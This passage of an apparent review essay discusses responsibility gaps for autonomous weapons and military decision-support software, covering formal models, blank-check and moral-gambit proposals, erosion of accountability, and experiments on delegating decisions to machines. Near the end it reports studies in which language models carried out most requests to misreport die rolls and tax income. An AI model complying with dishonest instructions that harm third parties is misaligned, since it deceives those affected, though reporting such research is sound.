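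Needing a dictator is alarming in politics, but armies often have one for a particular strike, the commander who approves it. The result therefore gives armies a reason to keep the whole decision with one officer. It also suggests a problem with decision-support systems, because if the software answers both questions and the officer cannot check its answers, he is a dictator only formally.

### Gaps that somebody chose

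Changing the order in which people act can close some gaps. Suppose the three officers vote openly, with A first and C last. By C's turn, the question about weapons has passed, and the question about civilians stands at one vote each. C can now prevent the strike for certain by answering that civilians may be inside. He answers that the house is empty, so he is responsible by Jiang and Naumov's definition. But he said what he believed, so this kind of responsibility can differ greatly from blameworthiness.

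Sometimes even the last person to act cannot prevent the harm. Jiang and Naumov describe two factories on a river, each with 20 kg of a pollutant that kills the fish at 15 kg. Factory A acts first and dumps its load, so B can no longer save the fish. A could not have guaranteed their survival either, since B might have dumped its own load. Neither factory is therefore responsible for the dead fish. But if A had held back, B would have decided the outcome and been responsible for any deaths. A is therefore responsible for this gap in responsibility, and Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that if *n* participants each act once, in a fixed order and knowing what the earlier ones did, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than *n*.

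An autonomous weapon fits awkwardly into this scheme. If it counts as a participant, the weapon itself may be responsible, which helps nobody. If it does not count, whoever launched it will usually be responsible, because leaving it switched off would have guaranteed that it killed no one. This supports Robillard only weakly, because a careful driver could also have guaranteed every pedestrian's safety by staying at home.

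Filler's 2026 chapter on military ethics, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, comes close to the idea of second-order responsibility without the mathematics. He argues that any accountability gap created by AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". An official who buys a weapon that no commander can understand is in much the same position as factory A. In Filler's account, developers answer for foreseeable design flaws and biases, operators for how they use the system in context, commanders for authorising it, and states for the laws that govern it. A commander who cannot explain when the system is reliable has not earned the right to delegate lethal action to it.

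Filler's model of accountability is the captain of an American warship, who can lose her command over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. The navy removes her because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her, and nobody has to prove that she foresaw the collision.

He also thinks software could make it easier to hold people to account. People have poor memories of decisions they made under stress, but a system can record what information it used and which options it rejected, and an investigator can then ask the commander about them. The record itself provides only traceability, because a log cannot be held responsible. Filler also warns that layers of confidence scores and validation checks can work as a "moral car wash", which lets leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own act. If a log shows that the software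 was 94% confident and that the commander approved the strike after eight seconds, a prosecutor could use it as evidence of haste, and a defence lawyer could use it as evidence that the commander followed procedure.

The *Vincennes* case supports Filler on both points, since the ship's recordings showed that the crew had misremembered events, yet nobody was punished. If gaps are choices, somebody should answer for them, but the institution that made the choice usually decides whether anyone has to.

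### Agreeing to take the blame

Another way to make sure that somebody answers for what a weapon does is to ask for a volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's claim that neither the programmer nor the machine can fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon does. They propose that a president or general should sign what they call a blank check, accepting blame in advance for whatever the weapons do. The officeholder would gain prestige and give up some freedom in return. They argue that no one should deploy the weapons unless someone signs.

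Champagne and Tonkens argue that people can agree to hold the signatory responsible for the deaths without claiming that the signatory caused them, just as they agree that the word "chair" refers to chairs. Scapegoating also assigns responsibility by agreement, but Champagne and Tonkens think that the signatory's informed consent removes the unfairness. They compare the signatory to a ship's captain who accepts blame for what her officers do. They call the arrangement an explicit social contract and, for consistency, would also credit the signatory with any good the weapons did.

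Champagne and Tonkens expect fewer people to volunteer to accept responsibility in advance for what the weapons do as disasters accumulate, though opponents might say that a new volunteer would come forward after each one. They also suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept this responsibility, since a general refusal might be enough to stop the weapons' development.

Imagine two commanders who launch identical, thoroughly tested weapons with equal care. Both weapons unforeseeably bomb surrendering soldiers. Only one commander has signed a blank check, agreeing to appear before an inquiry and accept certain consequences. This makes her accountable in a way that her colleague may not be. But she acted no worse than he did, and it is difficult to see how she could deserve more blame.

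The commander who signs resembles someone who guarantees a friend's loan. If the friend defaults, the guarantor owes the bank money, but nobody thinks she broke a promise to repay. People can volunteer for a debt in this way, but courts do not let a mother serve her son's prison sentence, even if she offers. Consent in advance can therefore produce accountability and liability. If the state imprisons the commander as though she were guilty, it makes her a scapegoat, although a willing one. If she was careless, she would be blameworthy even if she had signed nothing.

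In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a stricter version, the moral gambit. The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon would accept responsibility for its unpredictable effects as individuals, not merely because of their office. They would need to understand the system and the risks, and their institutions would have to audit its use and compensate for mistakes. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow this only for weapons that are not meant to kill or permanently injure anyone, because with lethal weapons the volunteer would be gambling with other people's lives. Their proposal therefore cannot justify the weapons that Sparrow was worried about.

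Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would enforce such a promise even for non-lethal weapons. He imagines an official, Jay, who takes the gambit and loses, and asks what would happen to him. American military justice leaves a lot to commanders, who can keep a case from going to trial and may have their own conduct to protect. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody. Jay might feel guilty, and outsiders might blame him, but he would probably keep his job.

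If armies did enforce the promise, Chomanski sees the opposite danger, that an officer who answers for a weapon's mistakes might leave it unused when it could have saved lives. In a similar case in the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

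Suppose human crews bomb the wrong building in 5% of attacks and the weapon does so in 2%. An officer who takes the blame only for the weapon's mistakes will prefer to send the crews, and in 100 attacks they will hit about three more wrong buildings than the weapon would. The incentive disappears if the officer answers for the crews' mistakes on the same terms. So this is a reason to extend the signature to every kind of strike rather than give it up.

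### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze (2022), in a paper also called *Mind the Gap*, accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system does harm, but argues that the people who made and used it still have to respond. When a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, everyone expects the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would seem to misunderstand what being a parent involves. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and who should feel something that a bystander need not.

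Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. It exists when a person cannot say exactly where their agency ends and another's begins, and it is stronger when the connection is central to who they are. Programmers choose a system's training data and goals and decide when it is ready, so they are entangled with what it does even if they never intended it. If a drone mistook a girl with a walkie-talkie for an enemy lookout and killed her, the programmers, soldiers and politicians involved would owe her family an apology, an explanation and, if possible, compensation. They should also fix the system, or perhaps give up military work.

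This requires more than the *ex gratia* payments after Iran Air 655, without treating a careful programmer as guilty. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that can demand an explanation, and entanglement provides only a reason to offer one. The parents at the dinner have to face the cousin, while a programmer may never learn the girl's name. Goetze also notes that computing associations rarely censure their members and cannot stop them from practising.

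### Four conditions that real institutions do not meet

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that beyond a certain point no institution can share out responsibility properly. Their theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another. It has four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only members whose actions made a difference to an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
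- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share of responsibility can exceed the probability that they could have assigned to the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share must exceed some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to exactly 100%.

Suppose a loop has *n* members. For example, an analyst might correct one program, which passes its findings to a second program, which ranks them for the analyst. Λ is the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop. The authors calculate it by multiplying how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. When an outcome depends only on the loop's members, Attributability rules out giving anyone else a share of responsibility. The authors calculate that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above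 1 − Λ, so the members' shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

With three members, the limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits cannot recover it unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. The theorem does not cover groups where people review the output but the machines do not respond to the review. It also does not cover a commander who launches a weapon and then loses contact with it, because the two are not in a feedback loop. It applies better to an analyst and a targeting program that keep adjusting to each other.

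Existing institutions often break these axioms even when no AI is involved. Criminal courts largely respect Attributability, but a treasury can pay for a death that none of its officials caused, and a blank check violates the axiom by design. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that a group can satisfy Non-Vacuity and Completeness at any level of autonomy by naming a human overseer who had no influence on the outcome, which amounts to scapegoating. Non-Vacuity failed after the downing of Iran Air 655, when the Pentagon found nobody on its own side at fault.

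Few institutions try to satisfy Completeness. Courts accept that some deaths are accidents, and Simpson and Müller's tolerance levels are meant to leave some mistakes without blame. When several people cause one injury, many legal systems let the victim claim the full amount from any of them, so the liabilities can add up to far more than 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker axiom that requires a group to assign only part of the responsibility. If half is enough, the limit for a loop of three rises to about 0.83.

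The proof depends mainly on the Foreseeability Bound, which is the least plausible of the four axioms. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death was one in six, so the axiom limits his responsibility to about 17%. If the victim dies, nobody is responsible for the other 83%, although there was no AI and only one person acted. A court would hold him responsible for the whole death, because he recognised a serious risk and had no good reason to take it. The same axiom would limit the commander's share of the nine deaths to 2%, the weapon's error rate in tests. If foreseeability is a threshold and not a cap, the proof fails, and the commander can be fully responsible for a result that he thought was unlikely.

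## From single cases to the erosion of a practice, from 2016

Suppose a court finds the commander who launched the weapon fully to blame for the nine deaths, so there is no responsibility gap. Several writers have argued that handing such decisions to algorithms still does damage. Some think it breaks an understanding between the people who fight, and others think it gradually changes what soldiers, officials and the public expect of one another.

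### A permission that nobody can pass on

Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers in battle without committing murder. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Skerker, Purves and Jenkins attribute this to a contract between the two sides and argue that an officer who uses an autonomous weapon breaks that contract.

The argument starts from everyone's duty to help protect other people's rights. Some rights, such as the right to collective security, need institutions to protect them, so people also have a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. This duty can require them to give up a claim against the people who work there. When a foreign police officer gives a tourist an order, he does not wrong her if he follows proper procedure, because she has given up her claim to be left alone.

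By enlisting, a soldier gives up his claim not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who serve a basically just state and obey the rules of war. In return, he may target them. Soldiers don't explicitly agree to this, but Skerker and colleagues think we can model them as having agreed, because the arrangement lets both armies do their duty and spares both needless suffering. The soldier keeps his claim against everyone else, so a terrorist who shoots him still wrongs him.

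Only someone who has duties, and can restrain himself for moral reasons, can hold a permission of this kind. Such restraint requires some understanding of what a life is worth to the person living it, which people gain by knowing that they will die and by caring about their own plans. A machine might follow every rule of war without that understanding, much as a small boy may refrain from hitting his brother only because he fears the consequences. Soldiers therefore cannot have given up their claim not to be killed by a machine.

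An enemy officer also cannot transfer his own permission to kill to the machine. A client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if it never makes a mistake. A volunteer wounded by the weapon can reasonably resent the officer, though he would have no good reason to resent an enemy rifleman who shot him.

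On this argument, someone is to blame where Sparrow found no one. But it shows at most that each use of the weapon breaks the contract, not that soldiers will stop honouring it. Soldiers who believe the enemy no longer treats them as equals might, for example, treat their prisoners worse, but Skerker and colleagues do not predict this.

### Who is party to the contract

Skerker and colleagues apply their model to volunteers and set conscripts aside. This is a large exception, since Russia and Ukraine have both sent mobilised men to the front. If a conscript gave up no rights, an enemy rifleman who shoots him wrongs him too, and the contract is no reason to think a machine would be worse. A defender could reply that the duty to support just institutions binds people whether or not they enlist, but then it is unclear what enlisting adds.

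Skerker and colleagues already apply that duty to civilians. Civilians want their own army to protect them, and armies can rarely fight without endangering civilians on the other side. They therefore accept some risk of dying as a side effect of an enemy attack if its military value outweighs the harm, but only when the attackers are people who weigh lives with proper reluctance. If a person and a machine calculated the same acceptable number of deaths and carried out the same attack, Skerker and colleagues would say that they had performed different actions. A villager might not care about the difference if the machine was less likely to hit her house. The argument also applies only to civilians who have an army fighting for them. A villager without one gets nothing in return for the risk, and even a careful human pilot may wrong her.

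Long-range weapons are another test, because a missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills. Skerker and colleagues reply that he still decides whom to target and can grapple with what he is doing. They require only that he have this capacity, whether or not he uses it. But by the same reasoning, most uses of decision-support systems would be acceptable. An officer who approves 100 targets a day from a computer's list, without thinking about any of them, can also grapple with what he is doing. His approvals would therefore not break the contract, even though critics most fear that human approval has become a formality in cases like his.

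The objection also doesn't apply to simple autonomous weapons. A critic might say that a weapon is either a tool, in which case the officer does the killing, or sophisticated enough to be a party to the contract itself. Skerker and colleagues accept that unsophisticated weapons are tools. For advanced ones, they distinguish moral mistakes from factual ones, such as taking a camera for a gun, and practical ones, such as reacting too late. A future weapon could follow the rules better than soldiers do by making fewer factual and practical mistakes, yet have no understanding of morality. Their objection is to that kind of weapon, and it is doubtful that any existing drone is one.

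Some philosophers reject the idea that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argued that people who defend their country against an unjust invasion do not lose their right to life, any more than someone who fights back against a mugger does. If McMahan is right, an invader who kills them wrongs them whether he uses a rifle or a robot. And if the invader has made himself liable to attack, it is hard to see how the defenders would wrong him by using a robot.

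Skerker and colleagues do not try to refute this. They want to explain why many people find killing by machine repugnant, and they think people who believe in the equality of combatants will feel this repugnance even if the belief is false. That may be enough for the erosion claim, because an army can lose a useful restraint even if the restraint rested on a mistake. But the claim then depends on how many soldiers hold the belief, and the evidence on that is thin. One of the three philosophers, drawing on a career with the US military, reports that its members overwhelmingly accept the equality of conventional opponents. One of them also admits to being no more averse to death by robot than to death by terrorist.

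### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) focuses more on how the public responds after a machine causes harm. He cites evidence that people everywhere want to punish wrongdoers, even when doing so harms their own interests, and that they match the punishment to how blameworthy someone is. As robots take over more work, they will cause more harm, even if each is safer than the person it replaced. But a robot cannot deserve punishment and, as Matthias and Sparrow argued, its makers often will not deserve it either. People will then want to punish someone even though no one deserves it, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

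A strict believer in retribution might say that nothing is missing, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unmet demand for punishment is dangerous. Officials may satisfy it by punishing a scapegoat, and if the courts refuse to do so, people may lose faith in the law. Compensation might not help much. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not content with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished. He also worries that manufacturers could exploit the tendency to blame humanlike machines by building robots that draw anger away from the company.

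Scapegoating would be hard to detect from conviction rates. Courts could punish as many people as before while paying less attention to who was at fault, and investigators who had a convenient culprit might stop looking for the cause.

Danaher was writing about everyday robots and set war aside. His argument is probably weaker for war, because the people who most want punishment are often foreigners who already had little faith in the attacking state's courts. Bereaved families also do not always want a culprit, as Nathan White's father showed after the Patriot shootdown. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that disputes about responsibility gaps partly continue an older disagreement about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. A follower of Strawson would say that a society has already lost something once its resentment no longer has a fair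 target, even if it convicts no innocent people.

### Explanations that officials cannot give

Convicting the commander might satisfy the wish for punishment and still leave the minister unable to tell parliament why the weapon chose that house. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four problems that writers often treat as one:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
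- **Moral accountability gap:** people cannot explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software.
- **Public accountability gap:** public officials cannot explain their decisions to a forum such as a parliament or a court.
- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. A soldier might know the law but be unable to resist superiors who press him to use a weapon unlawfully.

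The public accountability gap matters most for Locke's version of the social contract. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how computers have changed government offices. Case workers used to meet the people applying for benefits and had some discretion over the decision. Much of that discretion has since moved to the programmers who turn the law into code and the analysts who choose the data.

Outsiders rarely see these people's work. Many work for private companies that do not answer to voters and may refuse to disclose how their systems operate. Agencies also share so much data that a citizen may not know whom to ask about an error. In some American states, contractors could not or would not explain the mistakes of systems that allocated welfare benefits. All of this can happen with software that does not learn, so the problem is wider than the one Matthias described. White's widow faced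 a military version of this problem when she sued over the Patriot shootdown.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree with Simpson and Müller that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But they think setting a tolerance level assumes people already know what reasonable care means for software that behaves unpredictably, which is the point in dispute. This objection is slightly unfair, because regulators can set a limit on errors by counting results, as they do with drugs. However, the count would not help a minister explain any particular error.

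### Killing as a routine

Arkin hoped that robots would commit fewer atrocities because they feel no fear or anger. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that calm, well-organised killing also has a terrible history. In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country systematically and measured their success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the American military judged progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to treat almost anyone as an enemy.

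To explain how such systems weaken restraint, Renic and Schwarz use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in his 1973 work on mass violence. The first is authorisation. When an authority approves of violence, the people who carry it out feel that someone else has settled the moral question. Routine then divides the work into small tasks, so people have fewer decisions to make and concentrate on doing their own task well. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem to have no moral claims, and it also leads the killers to stop acting on their own judgement.

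Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all of these. An operator may defer to a computer as he would to a superior officer, especially if he has only seconds to disagree. Separate teams write the software and set the conditions for an attack, so each handles only part of the killing. The machine treats a person as a pattern in data that has passed some threshold.

Their closest recent example is the American drone programme, in which people still flew the aircraft. US officials first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but standards slipped as the strikes became routine. An intelligence source said that a target became just a "selector" to an analyst, and that staff stopped using the person's name. Barack Obama later said the machinery had started becoming too easy, and that he had imposed reforms to remind everyone involved that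 "this isn't target practice".

No algorithm chose when to fire in that programme, so it shows that a bureaucracy can loosen its standards without one. Obama's reforms suggest that leaders can notice this and try to reverse it. But Renic and Schwarz mention that the dehumanisation was mainly among policymakers, while many accounts of drone strikes describe intimacy and psychological strain. An autonomous weapon would remove the crews who watched the targets, who may have been the people most likely to object.

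Those crews made mistakes too. Renic and Schwarz cite an estimate that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. A weapon that identified people more accurately could save many lives while making its users less thoughtful about killing. Renic and Schwarz object that the machine lacks even the capacity to recognise when it ought to hold back. They do not claim that people usually behave well in war.

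### Answering to people or complying with rules

In her September 2026 essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs, Elke Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. She takes it to mean answering people who address you and regarding everyone your actions affect as a human being, not a data point. This resembles Darwall's view of accountability. Schwarz complains that discussions of "responsible AI" are mostly about how to make a system comply with the law, although lawful conduct can still be unethical. She fears that this habit will leave ethical thinking about new weapons with little substance.

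A word's origin proves little about ethics, but the complaint identifies a kind of erosion that legal records would not show. Imagine an air force that reviews every strike, finds each one lawful and publishes the results, but whose officers never explain to a family why they thought its house was worth bombing. Its compliance would look perfect. Filler similarly says that every option open to a wartime leader does harm that leaves "moral residue", even when the leader follows the rules.

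But legal rules can also make people answer for their decisions. If the law required an officer to write down the reasons for each strike and defend them before an inquiry, complying would mean doing part of what Schwarz wants. The danger comes mainly from rules that an organisation can satisfy without anyone giving reasons.

In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) suggests that the erosion of ethics in war might foreshadow a decline of ethical thinking in public life. This is the broadest form of the erosion claim, and evidence from armies alone cannot support it. There is also some historical reason to doubt it. In the 1960s and 1970s, American courts were making manufacturers more strictly liable for defective products while the American army was using body counts in Vietnam.

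### Reasons to accept a gap

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes writers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern and those who worry about them. The philosopher Daniel Tigard is in the first group. He argues that there is no gap if someone can fairly answer for a harm, and none if nobody can, because the demand for a responsible person was then mistaken.

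Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can exist. In 2022 he considered two objections to them, that they have bad consequences and that they violate the rules of just war, and found neither convincing. He has a point about consequences if only blame is missing, because a state can still compensate a victim's family and punish careless testing before anyone dies. But public accountability also includes explanation. Parliament can reasonably ask why a weapon bombed a house even if nobody deserves blame, and neither Tigard's argument nor a compensation payment would answer that question.

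Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He imagines a doctor with two patients, aged 80 and 50, who can save only one. Even if she has good reasons for her choice, she fails one of them. People in her position can tell themselves that there was no real conflict, hand the decision to someone else, or make it and live with the result. Handing it to another person moves the burden to them. A machine feels no burden, so letting it decide could spare everyone, but only if people accept that nobody will be responsible in the way the doctor would have been. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and he warns that some systems make tragic choices harder. The designers of a self-driving car may have to decide in advance whom it should hit.

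Danaher wants to relieve people of a burden that Skerker and colleagues value, because they think the capacity to suffer over killing someone is part of what qualifies a person to do it. Danaher's case is stronger in the hospital, where both patients want the doctor's help and could agree beforehand to a rule for choosing between them. A hospital could also spare the doctor this burden and remain accountable if a committee published the rule, let software apply it, and defended it to the families. An air force would find this much harder, because it keeps many of its targeting rules secret and the people it bombs have not agreed to them.

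### Measuring the loss

Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, proposes asking of any military technology whether using it will expand or contract the degree to which anyone in the organisation has to answer for the resulting harm. He calls this degree the accountability surface, adapting the term "attack surface", which describes how exposed a computer system is to hackers. The question applies equally to programs that list targets and weapons that attack them.

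Holland Michel thinks automation is likely to shrink the accountability surface. Users cannot detect some machine errors, and testers cannot fix faults they do not know about. If an analyst's software makes an error that goes undetected, everyone who later relies on the result can also be excused. But he warns against assuming that accountability works well now, and he expects the institutions of justice to wither if armies keep their procedures secret.

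He offers no unit of measurement. One possibility is to count wrongful strikes and how many of them a named person had to explain to an inquiry. The following figures are invented, except the error rates of 5% and 2%, which come from the earlier comparison of human crews with an autonomous weapon.

| | Strikes | Wrong buildings | Someone answers | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 1,000 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 |
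| Autonomous weapon | 1,000 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 18 |
| Autonomous weapon, used more often | 5,000 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 |

If the air force makes 1,000 strikes either way, the weapon hits fewer wrong buildings and fewer mistakes go unexplained. But a family whose house is hit by mistake is half as likely to get an explanation as it would be without the weapon. As Holland Michel points out, a technology can reduce both harm and accountability. If the weapon is so cheap that the air force makes five times as many strikes, the number of unexplained mistakes rises from 40 to 90. There would still be 10 inquiries, so a member of the public who counted only those would notice no change.

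Even a fall from 20% to 10% would show only that people escape scrutiny for strikes the weapon makes. If the erosion claim is right, scrutiny of human crews should fall too. Suppose the same air force still sends human crews on some missions, and the share of their mistakes that somebody has to explain falls from 20% to 12% after the weapon arrives. If similar air forces without the weapon saw no such fall, that would be good evidence that the practice was weakening. If the figure stayed at 20%, the loss of scrutiny would be confined to the weapon's strikes. Real comparisons would be harder to interpret, because an air force might use the weapon where there are few witnesses or record its mistakes less carefully.

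Armies could also improve the figures without improving accountability. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) proposes several safeguards, including named accountability roles and tests whose contents developers do not know in advance. He considers how such measures might have changed eight documented cases between 1988 and 2025, and concludes that no single one is enough. Naming an officer for every strike could immediately raise the share of mistakes that somebody answers for to 100%. But a mistake should not count as answered for if the named officer could neither understand the weapon nor stop the strike.

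## Experiments on delegation, blame and felt responsibility

Military records are too incomplete, and often too secret, for the kind of count described above, but economists and psychologists have tested parts of the argument on volunteers. Most of their experiments concern premise 4, that delegating a decision to an algorithm removes the human who could answer for it. Experiments can measure whether other people still hold someone in a commander's position responsible, how people behave when a machine acts for them, and how responsible they feel afterwards, but they can't settle whether a commander ought to answer for a death.

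### Punishing people who delegate

In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points, which they later exchanged for money. Student A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and student B and 1 each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to B. One of the other two could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

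In the main version, with 144 students, A lost an average of 4.27 points if he chose the unfair split himself. If he left the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. The students in A's position seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they couldn't.

In another version, with 132 students, A could delegate only to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. The die is a crude stand-in for an autonomous weapon, but neither can be punished. A lost 4.64 points when he chose the unfair split himself and 2.98 when the die picked it.

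Delegating to a person mostly shifted the punishment from A to B. Together they lost about 5.0 points when A made the unfair choice and about 5.3 when B made it on A's behalf. Delegating to the die reduced the total punishment from about 5.0 points to 3.7. Critics of autonomous weapons fear a similar effect on a larger scale.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula that assigns responsibility for a bad outcome according to how much each person's action raised its probability, with no share assigned to chance. Under this formula, the commander who launches a weapon with a 2% error rate is fully responsible if it bombs the wrong house, because he raised the probability from zero and no one else raised it further. The students were more lenient than the formula implies. They punished A more than a third less when he used the die.

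People can also shift blame to someone who had little power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that this worked even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. An operator who must approve a computer's targets, but has no practical way to check them, might be blamed in the same way. But the tactic can backfire. In *Shifting blame?* (Garofalo and Rott), decision-makers who had a spokesperson announce an unfair decision received more punishment, and so did the spokesperson.

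*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates. The 149 participants, at a German university, solved ten logic puzzles and got about four wrong on average. Each then decided whether a stranger's pay should depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for some, and for the rest an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The stranger could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

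Most people were generous even after a wrong answer. In the machine group, they gave an average bonus of 8.53 units to someone whose own answer was wrong and 12.96 to someone whose algorithm was wrong. The difference, worth about 44 cents, was statistically significant (p = 0.041). In the human group, the corresponding bonuses were 7.29 and 8.26, and the difference was not significant.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Feier and colleagues found significant leniency for delegating to machines but not to people, without reporting a test of whether the two effects differed. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 20% of the time. Participants also did little to exploit the leniency. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, which was not a significant difference either.

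Delegating to a person helped a lot in Zurich but little in Germany. In Zurich, the delegate deliberately took money from other people, so he was an obvious person to punish. In Germany, the delegate only made a mistake, and the stranger could not adjust the delegate's pay. The Patriot shootdowns were more like the German experiment, because the crews were mistaken about what they were firing at.

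### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation could also change what people are willing to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked American volunteers to report ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent per point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned an extra four cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it, which they instructed in one of three ways.

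| Who reported the rolls | What the volunteer did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Chose which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

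To cheat with rules, a volunteer had to spell out the false report, for example by telling the program to report every two as a six. With the dial, he could ask for profit and let the program do the misreporting. In a second study, 801 people could choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. Those who delegated behaved almost exactly like those in the first study. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, so people did not seek out the vaguer ones.

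The 15% figure partly reflects the design of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have picked that setting about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the size of the lies, so the design cannot explain the whole effect.

An order to destroy as many weapons stores as possible by morning resembles the dial, while a list of permitted targets and conditions is closer to the rules. Someone is still in charge under either order, so the experiment does not support premise 4 as written. It suggests a weaker version, in which the commander is still in charge but gains an excuse, because he never asked for that house to be destroyed. Arkin's readable rules and the limits on targets in the Geneva drafts would make this excuse harder to use.

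When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from machines as from human delegates. In a third study, 390 volunteers wrote instructions for both a person and a language model. By the volunteers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the person and those for the model. In a fourth study, volunteers had to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of the income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

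People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the models' percentages are out of date. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most. The human refusals support the objection to Robillard's office building example that replacing clerks with software removes people who might have refused.

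Other experiments had mixed results. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient significantly less. More generous people were more likely to involve the AI, so the drop was not simply due to selfish people choosing to use it. But in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The results may differ because selfish players in the second game also put their own money at risk. An air force that bombs a foreign village is closer to the first game, because others bear the harm.

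*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared how people treated a partner who had chosen to hand a decision to a language model with how they treated one whose decision the model took over at random. Participants were about equally generous in both cases, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour. They were therefore not noticeably more hostile to partners who chose to delegate, which is consistent with the leniency in the German experiment.

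### Judging the general who sent the robot

None of these games involved a death, but *AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, asked people to judge a decision about a drone strike. An artificial intelligence, an autonomous drone or a human pilot had to choose between attacking a terrorist compound, which risked killing a child, and cancelling the strike, which risked a terrorist attack. In the three surveys, 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the artificial intelligence. They blamed people and machines differently, apparently because they were more inclined to see a human pilot than a machine as part of a command structure that could justify the decision.

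In a later review, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) concluded that people apply the same norms to humans and machines when asked how each should decide. This counts against Strawson's expectation that people would take only the objective attitude towards a machine, since many are ready to criticise one, at least in a survey.

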